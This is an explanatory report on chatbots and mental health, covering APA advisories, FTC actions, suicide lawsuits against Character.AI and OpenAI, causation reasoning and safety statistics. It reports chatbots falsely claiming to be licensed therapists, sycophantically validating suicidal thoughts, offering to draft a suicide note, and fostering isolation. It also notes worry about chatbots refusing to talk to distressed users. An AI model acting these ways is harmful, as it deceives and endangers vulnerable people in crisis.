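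Clark chose both the chatbots and the proposals, so the 32% is not an estimate of how often real teenagers get bad advice. Still, a therapist who supported a third of these proposals would be a poor one, because Clark intended all of them to be clearly unwise.

Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, tested companion chatbots in April 2025 and concluded that no one under 18 should use them. In November they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and judged them unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots had become better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but they missed less obvious signs of illness and did worse as conversations grew longer. Common Sense campaigns for limits on children's use of these products, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its findings resemble those of Mpathic and *DistressBench*,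 which tested newer models.

These tests show that chatbots give teenagers some bad replies, which would be a problem for users of any age. None of them addresses the developmental argument that adolescents are more easily harmed than adults. To test that, researchers would need to follow adolescents and adults who use similar chatbots and compare their outcomes.

### What the APA asked for

The APA first appealed to regulators before either advisory, with a narrower complaint. In December 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, in a letter that became public the following month. Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* that two lawsuits against the companion chatbot company Character.AI prompted the letter. Evans wrote that chatbots misrepresenting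 themselves as human and as licensed professionals fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC."

In February 2025, Evans told an FTC panel about a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide and a 17-year-old in Texas who had become violent toward his parents (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). Both had talked to Character.AI chatbots that claimed to be therapists or psychologists. Evans said the chatbots had encouraged dangerous beliefs, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could have lost their license or faced legal liability.

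Character.AI replied that every chat carried a disclaimer telling users to treat what the characters say as fiction, with an extra warning on characters named as psychologists, therapists or doctors. It also said more than 80% of its users were adults. But when Dupré tried one of the site's popular therapist characters, it claimed to be a licensed human with a Harvard degree. A user who sees both the disclaimer and that reply has to decide which to believe, and this is harder for someone who is 14 or in distress.

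The complaint about impersonation doesn't depend on a theory of adolescent development, because a false claim to hold a license is deceptive to people of any age. The FTC had just penalized the company DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer." But the complaint doesn't cover much of what worries the APA, such as a chatbot that admits to being an AI and still flatters a lonely teenager for hours. The APA also urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that deals with hazardous products, to investigate. That request fits the broader worry better, because a product can be hazardous without deceiving anyone.

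The APA's language grew stronger when it testified before Congress. On September 3, 2025, in testimony for the American Psychological Association (2025), Vaile Wright told a House subcommittee that AI systems designed for adults are "not necessarily appropriate for youth." Thirteen days later, Prinstein told the Senate subcommittee that such systems are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth," and called this the June advisory's unequivocal central message. The June panel had asked for different designs for adolescents, but the advisory also describes AI's effects as nuanced and complex, which makes it hard to read its message as unequivocal.

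Prinstein asked Congress to make it illegal for a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional, and to require developers to tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to an AI. He wanted independent testing for psychological and social harms before the release of any system that children or adolescents may access. This goes further than the June panel's call to regulate systems designed for adolescents, and would cover general-purpose chatbots. He also asked for:

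- protective settings by default, with limits on features that maximize engagement
- a qualified human involved in high-stakes uses such as mental health care
- a ban on selling minors' data from their conversations with AI
- federal funding for long-term research, with access to companies' data

The first demand has a gap because, as Prinstein testified, "therapist" is an unregulated term in most states, unlike "psychologist." A ban on posing as a licensed professional would therefore cover the Character.AI chatbot called "Licensed CBT Therapist," but perhaps not one called "Therapist."

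### Whether to wait for better evidence

Prinstein responded to doubts about the evidence by saying that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act." He argued that decades of research on development already show where the risks lie, and that the country should not repeat its mistake with social media, when a lack of regulation allowed platforms to harm young people.

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disputes the premise about social media. In a 2024 review in Nature of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, she wrote that researchers had looked for large effects of social media on adolescents' mental health and found a mix of null, small and inconsistent associations. The links that studies did find over time suggested that young people who already had mental health problems used the platforms more or differently. Her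 review predates the APA's advisories and concerns a different technology, but the same explanation could account for the link between companion chatbots and loneliness.

If Odgers is right, social media is a poor precedent for assuming harm, but regulators may still have reason to act. Stopping chatbots from claiming licenses they don't have would deprive users of almost nothing, even if the developmental argument turned out to be wrong. Keeping teenagers away from chatbots entirely would be a greater loss, because some of them may have no one else to talk to. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune, can see at most 40 clients a week. He fears that regulation will hold back tools that could reach many more people, though he agrees that chatbots still need human supervision to conduct therapy.

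The November 2025 advisory takes more account of such drawbacks. Its panel of 15 experts considered general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps, but not digital treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. The panel advised people not to rely on these chatbots or apps for psychotherapy, but accepted that both might supplement a professional's care. It recognized that for some young people, such as those in unsafe homes, a chatbot may be the only private outlet. It also conceded that research on general-purpose chatbots for mental health had used methods too weak to support strong conclusions. The panel asked for randomized trials that compare chatbots with established treatments, which is a harder test than the comparison with a waitlist in the Therabot trial.

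For adolescents, the panel repeated Prinstein's demand for independent testing before release. It also wanted every app to have a rigorously tested crisis procedure that immediately gives users contact details for the 988 Lifeline and other human help.

Another of the panel's recommendations could work against this. To discourage emotional dependency, the panel asked developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. But it also said that mental health care requires an understanding of the user's history. A chatbot with no record of last week's conversation may seem less like a friend, but it also can't take into account any mention of suicide in that conversation. The panel didn't say how developers should balance these concerns.

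### What the FTC did

On September 11, 2025, five days before Prinstein's testimony, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Fortune (2025) reports that it sent orders to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), OpenAI and xAI. The FTC wanted to know what the companies had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions, limit use by children and teenagers, limit the potential harm to them, and inform users and parents of the risks.

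The FTC conducted the inquiry as a study, using a power that lets it demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a public report. The FTC's questions were closer to the APA's concerns about adolescents than to the APA's original complaint about fake therapists. But several other groups were also pressing for action, and the FTC's announcement does not credit the APA. In June, for instance, a coalition had filed the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) with the FTC and with the attorneys general and licensing boards of all 50 states.

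In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over harms to consumers, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The agency demanded internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects the demands to public concern about the most advanced models. It is not clear that the subpoenas continue the 2025 inquiry, since they cover much broader subjects than teenagers' mental health and Anthropic was not among the companies in that inquiry.

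## How clinicians reason about cause and responsibility

A regulator can act on a risk before anyone has proved that it killed someone. A family that sues over a death has to connect the product to that death, and people who argue about such cases often run together four separate claims:

- The chatbot missed a chance to help. A transcript can establish this, together with a clinical standard for what a good response would have been.
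- The chatbot gave dangerous information. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but often not whether the person relied on it or already knew it.
- The chatbot reinforced suicidal thinking or isolation. This is a claim about change over time, so it requires the full chat history and the accounts of people who knew the user. A few dark messages can't settle it, because someone who is getting worse for other reasons will also bring darker subjects to a chatbot.
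- The chatbot brought about a death that would not otherwise have happened. This requires a judgment about how the same person's life would have gone without the chatbot, which no transcript records.

### Why clinicians look for several causes

Clinicians seldom look for a single cause of a suicide. Elbarbary and colleagues note that risk has many sources even among patients who all have major depression. Mental illness, a recent loss and isolation can each add to the risk, and the combination differs from person to person. Clinicians therefore work on several of these at once. They may treat the depression, involve the family and agree on a written crisis plan, since any one of these steps might be enough to keep the person alive.

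A chatbot could be one of several causes of a death that might still not have happened without it, just as a fire needs both dry wood and a spark.

A contributing factor raises the chance of a death without being its only cause. People can be to blame for a contributing factor, as when a nurse ignores an alarm and shares responsibility for a patient's death, even if disease was the main cause. But a breakup may contribute to a suicide, and few people would blame the former partner for leaving. Blame depends on whether someone had a duty to take care, could foresee the danger and could reasonably have reduced it.

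The law makes similar distinctions. Juries in California, where many of the suits are pending, decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the only cause. It usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. A company therefore gains little by showing that a death had other causes, unless it can also show that the death would have happened without the chatbot.

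### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer was the 14-year-old in Florida whose death Evans described to the FTC. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot playing a fictional character drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that the company lacked adequate safeguards for a child who mentioned suicide. Most of these allegations concern reinforcement and isolation.

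Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. The judge did not accept that defense at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She also treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

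The family then reached a mediated settlement, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

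Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents' suit against OpenAI makes all four claims. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over months it became his closest confidant (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). They say it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, tried to displace his family, offered to draft a suicide note and gave him dangerous information in the hours before he died. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They allege that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

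OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued mainly that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds the claim that the family quoted selectively from his chats. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

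Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT was not the only cause of his death, but weak evidence that he would have died anyway, because very few people with such thoughts die by suicide in a given year. The 100 referrals count against the charge that ChatGPT ignored the danger. But they also suggest that it repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and a clinician whose patient came back after that many referrals would have tried something else. Neither the earlier thoughts nor the referrals rebut the allegation about dangerous information.

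Sophie Rottenberg, who had worked as a health policy analyst, died in February 2025 at age 29. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She hid how distressed she was from her parents and her best friend, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her friend later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

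Sophie's parents chose not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times that the chatbot had not killed Sophie but had catered to her impulse to hide the worst. This claim about isolation and a missed chance to get help is plausible but hard to test. Without a chatbot, Sophie might have told her therapist, or she might have told no one, as many patients did before chatbots existed. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognize signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, and to connect people with crisis resources. That describes ChatGPT in 2026, not the version Sophie used.

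The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. A judge combined 13 suits against OpenAI at the start of 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and the litigation could last for years. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment in the meantime (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

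Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can generally win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the product caused anyone's death.

### Why counting cases cannot prove cause

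The growing number of suits may suggest that chatbots are driving people to suicide. But some users of any popular product will die by suicide, whether or not the product has anything to do with it. The US suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, that they resemble the population as a whole, and that the chatbot has no effect on them. The expected number of suicides among them is

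50,000,000 × 14.2 / 100,000 = 7,100 a year,

or about 19 a day. Many of these people might have told the chatbot about their despair, so reporters could find a new and distressing transcript every day even if the chatbot had made no difference.

If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be 355 more deaths, for a total of 7,455. The national rate also rose by 5% between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, so a change of this size could easily have another explanation. Even if researchers could trace the increase to the chatbot, only about one in 21 of the deaths would be due to it, and they couldn't tell which ones from the totals. If the chatbot instead lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 355 fewer deaths, and no one could identify the people who had been saved.

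This arithmetic doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. It also has little bearing on a single case in which a transcript shows dangerous advice.

### What the available numbers show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. The system could also miss people who hint at their intentions. The estimate doesn't measure whether using ChatGPT leaves these people better or worse off.

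Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes described potentially harmful consequences of using chatbots, most often worsening delusions. These accounts are more informative than news stories because they come from clinicians who knew the patients. But clinicians record chatbot use only if it comes up and seems worth noting, so the 38 cases don't give a rate of harm. The notes also can't show how the same patients would have done without a chatbot.

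In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analyzed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project had collected through its website. People described their own experiences in 95 reports, and relatives, partners or others described someone else's in the other 90. Pairs of clinical raters coded each report and found delusional beliefs in 102, suicidal ideation in 11 and a death by suicide in four.

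Suicide was a small part of what people reported, but the survey did not ask about it systematically, so the 11 may be an undercount. Everyone who responded believed a chatbot had done harm, and nobody verified the accounts. Morrin and colleagues state that the reports do not establish prevalence or cause. Some people in Stanford's 19 chat logs also came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

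The evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the reports of harm. But the survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot. The survey also could not include anyone who had died. Elbarbary and colleagues rated it as high concern for bias.

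Controlled studies could separate a chatbot's effect from the troubles that lead people to use it, but they can hardly measure deaths because suicide is rare. At the national rate, researchers who enrolled 100,000 people in each group would expect about 14 suicides per group in a year. They therefore have to measure something more common, such as suicidal thoughts or the care people receive. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a pilot trial in which a chatbot built for emergency departments improved the delivery of evidence-based care to suicidal patients. This result is encouraging for that tool, but it provides little evidence about the effects of months of unsupervised conversation with ChatGPT.

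In controlled experiments published in Science in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. This supports one step in the argument that chatbots can isolate people, though a quarrel is very different from a suicidal crisis. To test the other steps, researchers would need to follow people over time, as Morrin and colleagues recommend.

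### Who is responsible for the design

Companies choose how their chatbots respond to suicidal people, whether or not chatbots raise the suicide rate. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, argues that companies create a foreseeable risk when they build products for engagement. Its *Litigation Case Study* describes chatbots as manipulative and exploitative when they use sycophancy and a humanlike manner to create a false sense of closeness. The states suing OpenAI make a similar argument about dependency, and the APA wants limits on features that maximize engagement.

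In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by LexisNexis. This defense gets weaker as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the risks. On the day the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Two months later, the company estimated how many users showed suicidal intent. But both statements came after Adam's death, so his case may depend on what internal documents show OpenAI knew beforehand.

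A better reply to the charge of manipulation is that warmth isn't harmful in itself and may help a lonely person talk. Sycophancy can also result from training on users' approval, without anyone intending to make users dependent. In that case the charge fails, but a company could still be negligent for releasing a model it knew was sycophantic.

Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University and a co-author of RAND's study, says clinicians have a duty that chatbots lack. If he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide, he must intervene, even if that means having the patient held against their will. He told O'Brien and Ortutay that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. Before Sophie Rottenberg's death, her therapist had a duty to act but didn't know she was suicidal, and no comparable duty applied to the company whose system stored her messages.

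This duty is harder to apply to a company, which would be acting on a classifier's guess about a stranger. A clinician has examined the patient and usually knows who and where they are. At ChatGPT's scale, even a low rate of false alarms could send police to many people who were not in danger, and users who feared this might stop confiding in anyone. Human review would reduce the errors. Spending five minutes on each of 1.35 million people a week would take 112,500 hours, or about 2,800 full-time staff, which is a large but not absurd number for a service with 900 million weekly users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

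Since May 2026, OpenAI has offered a limited form of intervention that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user appears to be in serious danger. OpenAI says a trained person reviews each alert before it goes out, and it aims to finish the review within an hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). This avoids sending police to strangers, but it helps only people who set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis. Parents can receive alerts about their teenagers, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found those alerts had failed.

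RAND's McBain worries about the opposite error, that chatbots will refuse to talk to people about their troubles. Care is scarce and people already turn to chatbots, so a refusal can hurt them. In *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, he told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots should not penalize people for sharing how they feel. He thinks someone who mentions suicidal thoughts should get sympathy and a crisis referral, and that a series of dangerous questions after that should trigger a stronger response. He would also let chatbots answer fewer kinds of risky questions from minors than from adults.

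A shortage of care doesn't explain every case, since Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that anyone with suicidal intent needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. McBain mostly agrees. He thinks chatbots could help many people with depression or anxiety, but should not handle emergencies unless trials show they can do it well. The practical disagreement is therefore only about how long a chatbot should keep talking while it tries to get someone to a human.

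OpenAI maintains that developers can fix many of these failures by working with clinicians. For its October 2025 update, more than 170 clinicians wrote model answers, rated replies and advised on policy. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is a relative figure, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 24% or from 2% to about 1%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so some hard cases may have no agreed standard to train toward.

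OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a change to address risk that builds up across conversations. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. This could ease the conflict in the APA's advice about memory, because a chatbot could consider last week's mention of suicide without remembering everything else about the user. OpenAI reports that the notes improved safe responses by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations.

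Clinicians' advice has evidently helped, but OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and results from outside tests are less consistent. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released shortly after the October update, did worse on RAND's questions than GPT-5 had. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found failures in five key areas. McBain wants an independent body to check chatbots against agreed benchmarks so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' own tests.
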